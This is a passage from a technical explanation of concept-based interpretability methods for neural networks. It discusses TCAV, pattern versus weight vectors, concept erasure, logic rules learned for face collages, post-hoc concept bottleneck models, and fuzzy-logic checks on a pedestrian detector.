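To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. In one version of the data, the caption always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced it with a random word with a certain probability, such as 30%. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they used.

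For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the image concept than for the caption concept. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without captions, and their TCAV scores for the image concept were also higher.

This "ground truth" is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Good accuracy on pictures without captions shows that the picture is enough, but a network might still rely on the caption when there is one. Still, TCAV did better than the heatmaps they compared it with. They showed 50 people heatmaps for the same networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. The participants correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

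The paper's medical example is a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that level and low for an irrelevant sign. For level 1, the score was also relatively high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

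The TCAV result does not obviously explain this mistake. A positive sensitivity means that more of these aneurysms would raise the score for level 1, which by itself makes the network less likely to choose level 2. An explanation would have to show that the aneurysms raise the score for level 2 even more.

### How classifier weights can point in the wrong direction

TCAV moves the activations along the weight vector of a classifier, on the assumption that they would move the same way if the picture had more stripes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the two directions can differ. Their paper is about brain measurements, but the argument applies to any linear classifier.

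Suppose that s is the amount of stripes in a picture and d is something unrelated, such as its brightness. One activation carries both and another carries only the brightness:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

A striped picture with s = 1 and d = 3 has activations (4, 3), while a brighter picture without stripes, with s = 0 and d = 4, has (4, 4). The first activation, x1, is 4 for both pictures, so it cannot distinguish them. But x1 − x2 = s, so a classifier with the weights (1, −1) can measure the stripes exactly. The classifier needs x2 to cancel the brightness, even though x2 contains no information about stripes.

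Adding stripes to a picture without changing its brightness raises x1 and leaves x2 the same, so the activations move along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call this direction the pattern. It describes how the activations change with the concept, while the weights are the right vector for reading the concept from the activations.

A step along (1, −1) raises x1 by 1 and lowers x2, the brightness, by 1. This corresponds to a picture with one unit less brightness and two units more stripes. TCAV therefore changes both at once and attributes the combined effect to the stripes. The table shows the result for four possible class scores, with the weights scaled to length 1.

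| Class score | Concept sensitivity with the weights | True effect of one more unit of stripes |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| −x2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 + 2x2 | −0.71 | 1 |

If the class score is −x2, the sensitivity is positive for every picture and the TCAV score is 1, although stripes have no effect. TCAV can also miss a real effect, as it does for x1 + x2, or give it the wrong sign, as it does for x1 + 2x2. The significance test does not help, because the classifier's weights are much the same with every set of random pictures.

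The useless activation can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two groups differ in their average on the first channel but not on the second. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps cancel it.

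Haufe and colleagues also provide a formula for converting weights into a pattern. For a single concept, it is

pattern ∝ Σw

where w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each activation varies and how it varies together with the others. Equivalently, the entry for each activation is its covariance with the classifier's output w·x. In the stripes example, the output is s. If stripes and brightness are independent, the covariance of x1 with s is the variance of s, and the covariance of x2 with s is 0. The pattern therefore points along (1, 0), as it should. The weights and the pattern have the same direction if the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally, but activations in a trained network are rarely like this.

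*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the problem arises inside neural networks. It points out that the unrelated variation largely determines the direction of the weights. If brightness affected the two activations in a different ratio, the weights would have to change direction to keep cancelling it, whereas a change in how stripes affected the activations would require only a new length or sign. For the neurons of VGG16, Kindermans and colleagues found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weight vector did. This suggests that the weights in real networks cancel a good deal of unrelated variation.

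### Concept vectors from differences of means

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the correction to concept vectors. With yes-or-no labels, their pattern-based concept vector is simply

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

In the stripes example, the average of x1 is higher for striped pictures and the average of x2 is the same for both groups, so v points along (1, 0). Finding v this way doesn't require training a classifier or tuning any settings.

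To measure which kind of vector is closer to the truth, Pahde and colleagues needed pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. They created them in three collections:

- In photographs of skin lesions, they added a timestamp to 1% of the training pictures of melanomas.
- In X-rays of children's hands, which a network used to estimate age, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one age group.
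- In computer-generated pictures of birds, they defined each of ten kinds of bird by a single part, such as its wings, and chose the other parts at random.

For each pair, the difference between the activations with and without the concept gives the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, which they were trained to do.

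Pahde and colleagues also used the bird pictures to test TCAV, because a network can recognize each kind of bird only by its defining part. They reported how far the TCAV scores were from 0.5, where the largest possible distance is 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based vectors reached this maximum, but the classifier weights did not. For birds defined by their wings, the weights in VGG16 gave a negative sensitivity in some pictures, wrongly suggesting that the defining wings made the network less likely to recognize the bird. The distance from 0.5 does not reveal such errors, because scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5.

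In a third network, ResNet18, every kind of vector reached the maximum score. This may not mean much, because if Pahde and colleagues took the activations after the last block, only averaging and one linear layer follow, and almost any vector would score 0 or 1. They also found that the vectors for ResNet18 did not locate the parts well.

In another experiment, they retrained the networks with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, to make them ignore the timestamp or the brightness. This works only if the concept vector points in the right direction. In VGG16, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the relevance that a heatmap method assigned to the picture before retraining. Retraining with the pattern-based vector reduced this to 26%, compared with 54% to 60% for classifier weights. In ResNet18, the pattern-based vector raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while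 the best classifier weights reached 60%, but accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%. For the brightened X-rays, some classifier weights did better than the pattern-based vector.

A difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of pictures. If the striped pictures in the example are also brighter by one unit on average, the difference of means is (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), and a class score of −x2 would seem to respond negatively to stripes. The classifier could still measure the stripes correctly with the weights (1, −1). The correction therefore works best if the two groups are alike in everything except the concept. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research, and recommend classifier weights for tasks that only require detecting a concept.

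### How much the result depends on the random pictures

A concept vector also depends on which random examples it is trained on. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another with the same network and concept. They studied how this variation changes with the number of random examples when the concept examples stay the same.

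They measured the variability of a concept vector by adding up the variances of its entries. For logistic regression, the method described in the first section, they proved under mild assumptions that for large N

variability ≈ c/N

where c is a constant that depends on the network, the layer and the concept. Ten times as many random examples reduce the variance to a tenth, and therefore the typical deviation to about a third. They derived the same rate for other ways of computing the vector, including the difference of means.

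The experiments used 50 concept vectors for each number of random examples, N, which ranged from 10 to 300. The main networks included ResNet-50, a vision transformer, two language models, two models that process both images and text, and a small network that predicts income from census data. The variability of the vectors fell approximately as 1/N in all of them, as did the variance of the concept sensitivity for a single input.

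In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score instead stayed about the same as N grew, or fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. The class score x1 + x2 from the worked example is an extreme case, since its gradient is (1, 1) and the sensitivity with exact weights is 0. If one set of random pictures gives the vector (0.72, −0.69), the sensitivity is 0.03 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1. If another gives (0.69, −0.72), the sensitivity is −0.03 and the score is 0. More random pictures bring the vector closer to the exact one, but the sensitivity is still as likely to be positive as negative.

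Averaging over several runs solves this problem, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples among many runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. This supports Kim and colleagues' practice of repeating the training. For a stable concept vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single run with as many examples as possible, using the difference of means. One study they cite found this method about 46 times faster than logistic regression.

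A vector can be stable and still be wrong. With enough random pictures, logistic regression in the worked example would settle on a vector close to (1, −1), which would consistently lead to the false conclusion that −x2 depends on stripes.

The analysis also leaves out the choice of concept pictures, which can matter more. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research in which vectors for the same concept, trained on different collections, had a low cosine similarity. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found that their concept models trained on Broden did not work well on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they built new training sets of 4,374 pictures for "snake" and 362 for a transition between fine and coarse detail. When they retrained the main network from scratch, concept models trained on these sets for the same layer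 usually reached similar accuracy. But accuracy can be stable even if the direction is wrong, as in the stripes example.

### Adding or erasing a concept

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss a network's response to a larger change in a concept. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, z − 1), where z is the amount of stripes the layer represents. For a picture with z = 0.5, the output and the gradient are both 0, so the concept sensitivity is 0. Yet increasing z to 1.5 would raise the output to 0.5.

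*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) describes an alternative that makes a larger shift in a picture's activations along the concept vector, runs the rest of the network and records how the prediction changes. This captures effects that appear only past a certain threshold. But a large shift can produce activations that no real picture would cause, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to its ordinary decisions. The method also takes its direction from the weights of a logistic regression, so it would make the same mistake with −x2 as TCAV.

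The opposite approach is to remove the concept. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. In one illustration, the method removes information about part of speech from the vector for the word "ran" and passes the altered vector to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions get much worse, the model was using the part of speech, and if they stay the same, the information was present but not needed.

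The simplest way to erase a concept is to remove the component of the activations that lies along the weight vector:

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

The concept model's weighted sum is then 0 for every input, so the model can no longer distinguish between inputs. In the stripes example, w·x = s and |w|² = 2, so the formula subtracts s/2 from x1 and adds s/2 to x2. Both activations become d + s/2. The second activation did not depend on stripes before but now does, so a class score of −x2 changes even though it did not depend on the concept.

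Erasing the concept along its pattern avoids this. The method uses the weights to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern (1, 0). The activations become (d, d), as they would be for the same picture without stripes, and −x2 does not change. The method needs both vectors because the pattern alone cannot separate the stripes from the brightness in x1.

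The first erasure is also incomplete. Both activations still contain s/2, so a new concept model trained on them would do somewhat better than chance. Repeating the procedure would remove this remainder, but in a layer with only two activations it would also remove the brightness. If the output then got worse, it would be unclear which loss was responsible. One way to check for such damage is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as one of the method's assumptions that some procedure can remove only the intended information.

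Erasing a concept and adding it can lead to different conclusions about whether a decision depends on it, even if the concept's direction is right. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a zebra if it has either stripes or an upright mane. Erasing the stripes from a zebra's activations doesn't change the output, because the mane is still there, but adding stripes to the activations of a horse with a flat mane does. Erasure tests whether the concept is necessary for a decision, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts it with activation patching, which tests whether the concept is sufficient. Patching inserts activations from an input that has the concept into the network's run on an input that doesn't. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did similar experiments with trains, but they inserted median values instead of activations from a single image.

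The most direct test changes the input itself. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) measures the average difference in a classifier's output between pictures that differ only in whether a concept is present. This needs neither a concept vector nor access to the activations. The paper uses TCAV as a baseline and describes it as relying purely on correlations. TCAV does find its concept vector from correlations, but the gradient measures how a change in the activations affects the output.

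The altered pictures are hard to obtain. Three of the four collections in the paper were designed so that the researchers could change a concept and generate the picture again. The fourth, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities, which can't be regenerated this way. For these, the researchers made the altered versions with a generative model, which may change other things along with the concept.

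Researchers can paste some concepts, such as a timestamp, into a picture without a generative model. They can then compare the pictures with and without the timestamp to measure both its effect on the output and, as in Pahde and colleagues' experiments, the direction in which it moves the activations. Stripes are harder to add to a horse without changing anything else, so for concepts like these researchers still depend on vectors estimated from separate sets of pictures.

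## Rearranged faces and rules that reproduce a network's decisions

TCAV measures the effect of one concept at a time, but some decisions depend on how several parts are arranged. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) give the example of a tower, whose windows are stacked, and a bungalow, whose windows are side by side. A heatmap that highlights the windows cannot show this difference. They used concept models to describe pictures by their parts and positions, and used a program to find a logical rule that reproduces the main network's decisions. The program learned its rules from the network's outputs, whereas people wrote the rules in advance in the toy train study.

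### Faces with their parts moved

Rabold and colleagues made each collage by covering the features of a photographed face with skin-like texture and pasting in eyes, a nose and a mouth cut from photographs of faces. The parts were in their usual places in half of the collages and swapped in the other half. Both kinds contain pasted parts, so traces of the pasting do not distinguish them.

The main networks were AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 (a relative of ResNet-50), all pretrained on ImageNet. Rabold and colleagues trained the fully connected layers and the last two convolutional layers (in ResNeXt-50, the last two blocks) on 18,002 collages to tell faces from rearranged faces. After one pass over these collages, each network classified more than 99% of 1,998 test collages correctly.

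For each of the three parts, they then used 452 collages with outlined parts to train and validate linear concept models, and 48 more to test them. The models took windows of activation map positions and predicted whether each lay over the part. A window counted as positive if its overlap with the outlined part exceeded a threshold, such as 0.5 for the nose. The loss was mainly the Dice loss, with a small class-weighted term. The table gives the set IoU in the best layer for each part.

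| Part | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.27 (layer 2) | 0.35 (layer 6) | 0.30 (block 7) |
| Nose | 0.23 (layer 2) | 0.33 (layer 7) | 0.26 (block 6) |
| Mouth | 0.24 (layer 2) | 0.30 (layer 6) | 0.24 (block 5) |

The scores are modest, and Rabold and colleagues suspect that the coarse activation maps still limited them. The coarse maps might also explain why earlier layers gave the best scores, whereas Schwalbe found body parts more easily in later layers.

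Rabold and colleagues did not retrain any of the layers in the table, so the concept models found eyes, noses and mouths using features that the networks had learned from ImageNet. The concept models' success is not evidence that learning to recognize faces taught the networks anything about these parts.

### Averaging fifteen concept models

Two linear models for the same concept can have different weights, because the result depends on the choice and order of the training images and on the random starting weights. Rabold and colleagues trained 15 models for each part and layer and averaged them.

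Models with longer weight vectors would have more influence on a plain average, even though multiplying a model's w and b by the same positive number doesn't move its boundary. They therefore divided each model's w and b by the length of w before averaging.

Suppose one model has w = (4, 0) and b = −4, and another has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The plain average of the weights is (2.3, 0.4), which is only 10 degrees from the first vector and 43 degrees from the second. Dividing each model's w and b by the length of w turns the first model into (1, 0) with b = −1 and leaves the second unchanged. The average is then (0.8, 0.4) with b = −1, and its direction is exactly halfway between the two.

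The averaged models scored about as well as the single ones or slightly better. The average cosine similarity between the single vectors and the averaged vector was 0.98 in ResNeXt-50, 0.94 to 0.96 in AlexNet and 0.80 to 0.90 in VGG16. VGG16 had the least stable vectors even though it had the highest set IoU for every part, so a good score does not guarantee a stable direction.

### From a picture to logical facts

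The concept models turn each collage into three masks, one per part. Rabold and colleagues kept the largest connected region of the nose and mouth masks and the two largest regions of the eye mask, and treated the rest as noise. For each region, they took the point halfway between its left and right edges and halfway between its top and bottom as the part's position.

Suppose the left eye in a collage is centred 80 pixels from the left edge and 90 from the top, or (80, 90) for short. The right eye is at (144, 90), the nose at (112, 130) and the mouth at (112, 165). One part is "top of" another if it is higher and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. The left eye is 40 pixels above the nose and 32 pixels to its left, so it is top of the nose. By the corresponding definition it is also left of the nose, since 40 is less than twice 32. The facts about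 this collage, f1, include:

```
contains(f1, n1)    isa(n1, nose)
contains(f1, m1)    isa(m1, mouth)
contains(f1, e1)    isa(e1, eye)
top_of(n1, m1)      top_of(e1, n1)      left_of(e1, n1)
```

"Right of" and "bottom of" would be redundant because they are the reverse of the other two relations. Each fact is either true or false, unlike in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree.

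This step uses only the centres of the masks, so the masks can be rough. A set IoU of 0.3 can be enough if the centres are in the right order.

### How inductive logic programming finds a rule

Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that are true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. Rabold and colleagues used Aleph, a general-purpose program for this, which works as follows:

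1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet.
2. Write the most specific rule that fits it, with every known fact about the example as a condition.
3. Search for a more general rule that uses only some of these conditions, covers as many positive examples as possible and avoids the negative ones.
4. Set aside the positive examples that the new rule covers, and start again with one that remains.

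For the collage above, the most specific rule has 16 conditions: four that name the parts, four that give their types and eight that relate their positions. The rule doesn't need the condition that the right eye is to the right of the nose, but without the condition that the nose is above the mouth, it might also cover collages in which the nose and mouth are swapped.

Aleph learned from 100 collages, labelled with the main network's outputs instead of the correct answers. The network classified half of them as faces. For each half, Rabold and colleagues chose the collages with outputs closest to 0.5, to show where the network's classification changes. The selection still included outputs of 0 and 1, so there cannot have been many borderline cases.

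For VGG16, a single rule was enough. A picture is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some other part is above the nose. The rule for ResNeXt-50 was the same. AlexNet's rule requires a nose, a mouth and another part that is above both and to the left of the nose.

Rabold and colleagues compared the rules with the networks on 1,998 test collages. Fidelity, the share of collages on which the two agree, was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50.

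### What fidelity leaves open

Each network is correct on more than 99% of the collages, so any rule that always gives the correct answer will have a fidelity above 99%, however the network reaches its decisions. Someone who had never used the networks could have written such a rule from the description of the data. The rules' high fidelity therefore doesn't show that they explain how the networks recognize faces.

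The rule for VGG16 appears to be of this kind. If the collages only swap parts among the four original places, there are 12 arrangements, counting the two eyes as interchangeable. Only one place has another above it and another below it, so the nose must be there and the mouth must be at the bottom, which leaves the other two places for the eyes. The rule is therefore true only of the correct arrangement.

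With the positions in the example above, AlexNet's rule also picks out only the correct arrangement, even though it does not specify the order of nose and mouth. If the two changed places, the nose would be 75 pixels below the left eye and only 32 pixels to the right of it, and the line between them would be too steep for the eye to count as left of the nose. The difference between the rules is therefore weak evidence that the networks work differently.

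A network could classify the collages just as well without representing any relation between parts. For example, it could check whether the middle of the picture looks like a nose and the area below it looks like a mouth. Moving all the parts down by the same distance could distinguish these strategies, because the rule would still hold but a network that checks fixed places might no longer recognize a face. Erasing one eye would also be informative, since the rule requires only one part above the nose.

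Fidelity on the network's mistakes would be a more informative measure, because a rule that captures how the network decides should make the same mistakes. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of the 1,998 collages. A rule that always gives the correct answer reproduces none of those mistakes, yet its overall fidelity is 99.5%, only half a percentage point lower than that of a rule that matches the network on every collage. Rabold and colleagues do not report fidelity on the mistakes.

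The choice of concepts also limits the explanation. Aleph received only facts about eyes, noses and mouths, so it could not have found that a network relied on, say, shadows around the pasted parts. Rabold and colleagues call the data rather constructed and the experiment a proof of concept. They also say they did not check whether the chosen concepts are complete.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness as

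completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (main network's accuracy − chance)

To find the accuracy with concept scores, they score every concept at every position in a layer and set low scores to zero. They then train a small network to convert these scores back into the layer's activations, and run the rest of the main network on them. If a face network is 99% accurate, chance is 50%, and the concept scores for eyes, noses and mouths give 94%, completeness is (94 − 50)/(99 − 50), or about 0.90. A low value means that the concepts leave out something the network needs, but it does not identify what.

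Completeness is a property of a set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is 1 if an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. The full set then has a completeness of 1, but removing any one concept lowers it to 0, because the rest predict the output no better than chance. So ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still not be enough to explain a network's predictions. To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues adapt Shapley values, which average how much each concept adds to completeness over every possible order of adding them. If the example has two concepts, each receives half the credit.

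This measure has some of the same weaknesses as fidelity. Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, so it does not measure whether the reconstructed activations lead to the same mistakes as the original ones. The small network that converts the scores has 500 hidden units, so it could also compute the correct class itself and output activations typical of that class. High completeness therefore shows that the concept scores contain enough information for the task, but not that the main network uses that information in the same way.

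### Classifying birds from concept scores

A weighted sum of concept scores is a simpler alternative to logical rules. It could not distinguish the collages if the scores only indicated which parts are present, because every collage contains two eyes, a nose and a mouth. It is better suited to classes that differ in what their parts look like, such as bird species.

Researchers call a network that first predicts concepts and then uses only those predictions to choose the class a concept bottleneck model. Training one normally requires concept labels throughout the training data. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build the bottleneck from a network that has already been through training:

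1. Train a linear concept model for each concept on 50 pictures with it and 50 without it.
2. Compute a score for each concept and picture by projecting the picture's activations onto the concept vector.
3. Train a linear layer to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

Multiplying a concept's score by its weight for a class gives that concept's contribution to the class, so a person can list the concepts that counted for or against a species.

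Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing shape, back pattern and eye colour. The main network, a ResNet18, identified 61.2% of the test birds correctly, and the post-hoc bottleneck identified 58.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck built on the same fixed layers reached 62.9% when it had all the concept labels in the training data. It needed about 20 times as many labels as the post-hoc version to reach similar accuracy.

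Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, dropping from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a version with a residual, a second linear layer that takes the activations as input and corrects the concept-based prediction. This raised accuracy to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and 61.0% on the birds. The correction can't be interpreted in terms of concepts, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as preserving performance but making the model less faithful to the bottleneck. A replication study, *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed most of the original claims but could not sufficiently replicate some results.

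Even equal accuracy would not show that the bottleneck explains the main network, because the bottleneck's weights describe a new classifier that replaces the network's last layer. The two models could be right about different birds, so with accuracies of 61.2% and 58.8%, they might agree on as few as 20% of the photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect.

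The bottleneck helped people correct its decisions. In each of nine tests, the training pictures paired one class with something misleading, such as a cat on every keyboard, that was absent from the test pictures. Thirty volunteers looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and removed those that seemed irrelevant, spending about 34 seconds on each test. Average accuracy on the affected classes rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The concept names must therefore have matched, at least roughly, what the concept scores measured.

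### Why random concepts can work as well as real ones

In other cases the concept names mean little. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. As they added more random vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random vectors.

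Random concepts can also have high completeness, because a classifier can recover the activations from enough weighted sums of them. For two activations x1 and x2, take the meaningless scores s1 = x1 + 2·x2 and s2 = 3·x1 − x2. Then x1 = (s1 + 2·s2)/7 and x2 = (3·s1 − s2)/7, so a linear layer that takes s1 and s2 as input can compute anything that one taking x1 and x2 can. If a layer has hundreds of activations that vary in only a few directions, far fewer scores than activations may be enough.

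Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, using computer-generated pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared two ways of choosing among 36 classes, a layer trained on the concept scores and a fixed rule that is optimal if the scores are correct.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained layer | Fixed rule |
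|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels for pictures of a different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels for task pictures, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels for task pictures from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer was always correct, even when the fixed rule did little better than the 3% expected from guessing. It can adapt to wrong scores as long as they differ between classes. If the score for "striped" responds to the colour red instead, the layer learns to use it to recognise red objects, and anyone who reads its weights will draw the wrong conclusion about stripes.

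The second row illustrates the risk of taking concept examples from another collection. Its concept models were 98% accurate on pictures like their training examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to distinguish the two collections by their activations. The classifier's performance had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy, and the test needs no concept labels for the task.

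The last two rows show that the kind of labelling error matters. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but the concept model learns systematic ones. For example, if a program labels every picture of water as containing a boat, the model will learn to detect water instead of boats.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) tries to avoid choosing concepts in advance. It extracts directions from the main network's activations, then uses vision-language models to name and rate them. The resulting set of concepts is less likely to omit something the network represents, but the names still need checking.

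### Recognizing a wing from the head

The concept labels for the bird photographs contain less information about species than the accuracies suggest. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the 112 concept labels that people gave each photograph. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, and a concept score can convey finer differences than "present" or "absent", so a model that uses only the named concepts could exceed 37.5%. But the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy of 58.8% is well above that, so its concept scores probably contain information about species that their names do not express.

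The usual training labels encourage this. Most studies of CUB give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote over the individual photographs. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotator's judgement of the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. For example, a label may give the colour of a bird's legs even when they are hidden in the photograph. A concept model that scores much higher than 82% on such labels must be predicting some features that are not visible, presumably by recognizing the species.

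*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that linear concept models trained on an ordinary bird classifier got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, while a network trained as a bottleneck got about 3% wrong. Because birds of the same species share the same labels, the bottleneck's lower error may partly reflect better recognition of species rather than parts.

To find out where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the picture could affect a concept score. These networks received concept labels during training, so they were not post-hoc bottlenecks. With a ResNet-50, a linear classifier predicted 72% of the species from the concept scores. When each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to what can be predicted from the concept labels alone. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%.

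Saralajew and colleagues also used the patches to check where each concept model found its evidence. They counted a score as well placed if its strongest patch was near the labelled part, within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. With shared labels, this was true of 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The models often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head identifies the species well, so if every bird of a species has the same wing label, the head predicts that label as well as the wing does.

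Labels for individual photographs reduced the problem. With them, 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts were well placed, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts were, so most scores for the smallest parts still came from elsewhere.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept refers to. This lowered the patch-based network's concept scores by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then tested a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck that passes additional information about each concept to the classifier. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the concept scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person inspecting them would not have noticed that the evidence was gone.

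## Checking a pedestrian detector against rules about body parts

Concept models can also check a network while it is in use. People write a rule that the outputs should obey, and a program tests each output against it, using concept models to supply facts that the network does not output. *Concept Embeddings for Fuzzy Logic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) did this for pedestrian detection with the rule that a body part belongs to a person. If the activations indicate a leg where the detector reports nobody, the detector may have missed someone. Unlike the rules for the rearranged faces, which came from the networks' own outputs, this rule comes from general knowledge, so a breach can reveal a mistake.

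They tested two detectors trained on MS COCO: Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size. For each detector, they trained linear concept models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. They drew the labels as lines and dots from keypoints, as in Schwalbe's earlier study of body parts, but made them twice as wide. The check adds little computation because it uses activations that the detector already computes.

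### Fuzzy truth values

The rule is that if a pixel shows a body part, that pixel belongs to a person. The concept models provide a score for each body part. For "person", Schwalbe and colleagues gave every pixel inside a predicted box the score of that box, so background in the corner of a box also counts as "person".

Ordinary logic needs statements that are true or false, so one would have to cut off the scores at a threshold and treat 0.51 the same as 0.99. Fuzzy logic instead accepts any truth value between 0 and 1. One common version uses these formulas:

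not a = 1 − a

a or b = a + b − ab

if a then b = (not a) or b = 1 − a + ab

If a pixel has a truth value of 0.9 for "body part" and 0.1 for "person", the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the alarm value is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. If the detector had given the person a score of 0.95, the alarm value would be only 0.045. It would also be low on an empty road, where there is no sign of a body part.

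Some other definitions of "if a then b" are unsuitable, such as b/a capped at 1. On an empty road with scores of 0.02 for "body part" and 0.002 for "person", this definition gives a truth value of 0.1 and therefore an alarm value of 0.9, although neither score suggests that anyone is there. In preliminary experiments, definitions of this kind caused many false alarms.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

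A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so about 30% of the pixels with a score of 0.3 for "leg" should belong to a leg. Calibration matters more for a rule than for a single mask, because the rule combines the scores of several models. Suppose all five concept models output 0.1 for a patch of background and the detector reports nobody there. Joining the scores with "or" gives an alarm value of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If only 1% of such pixels belong to each part, calibrated scores would be 0.01 and the alarm value would be about 0.05.

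Calibration depends on the loss function. For pixels that have a 30% chance of belonging to a leg, ordinary cross-entropy, the penalty introduced in the first section, is lowest on average at a score of 0.3. If errors on leg pixels have a weight of 0.96 and other errors a weight of 0.04, it is lowest at 0.91. The Dice loss rewards overlap, which is usually highest when the model marks each pixel completely or not at all, so it pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

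Schwalbe and colleagues grouped pixels by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its pixels that belonged to the body part. In Mask R-CNN, the largest gap between the two in any group, averaged over the five parts, was 0.15 for ordinary cross-entropy, 0.62 for the Dice loss and 0.88 for class-weighted cross-entropy. The average gap for the Dice loss was only 0.01, but this is weak reassurance because most pixels are background with scores near 0.

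They also recalibrated the trained models with a Laplace approximation, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights instead of using one. This reduced the largest gap for the Dice loss to 0.45 and barely changed the largest gap for ordinary cross-entropy.

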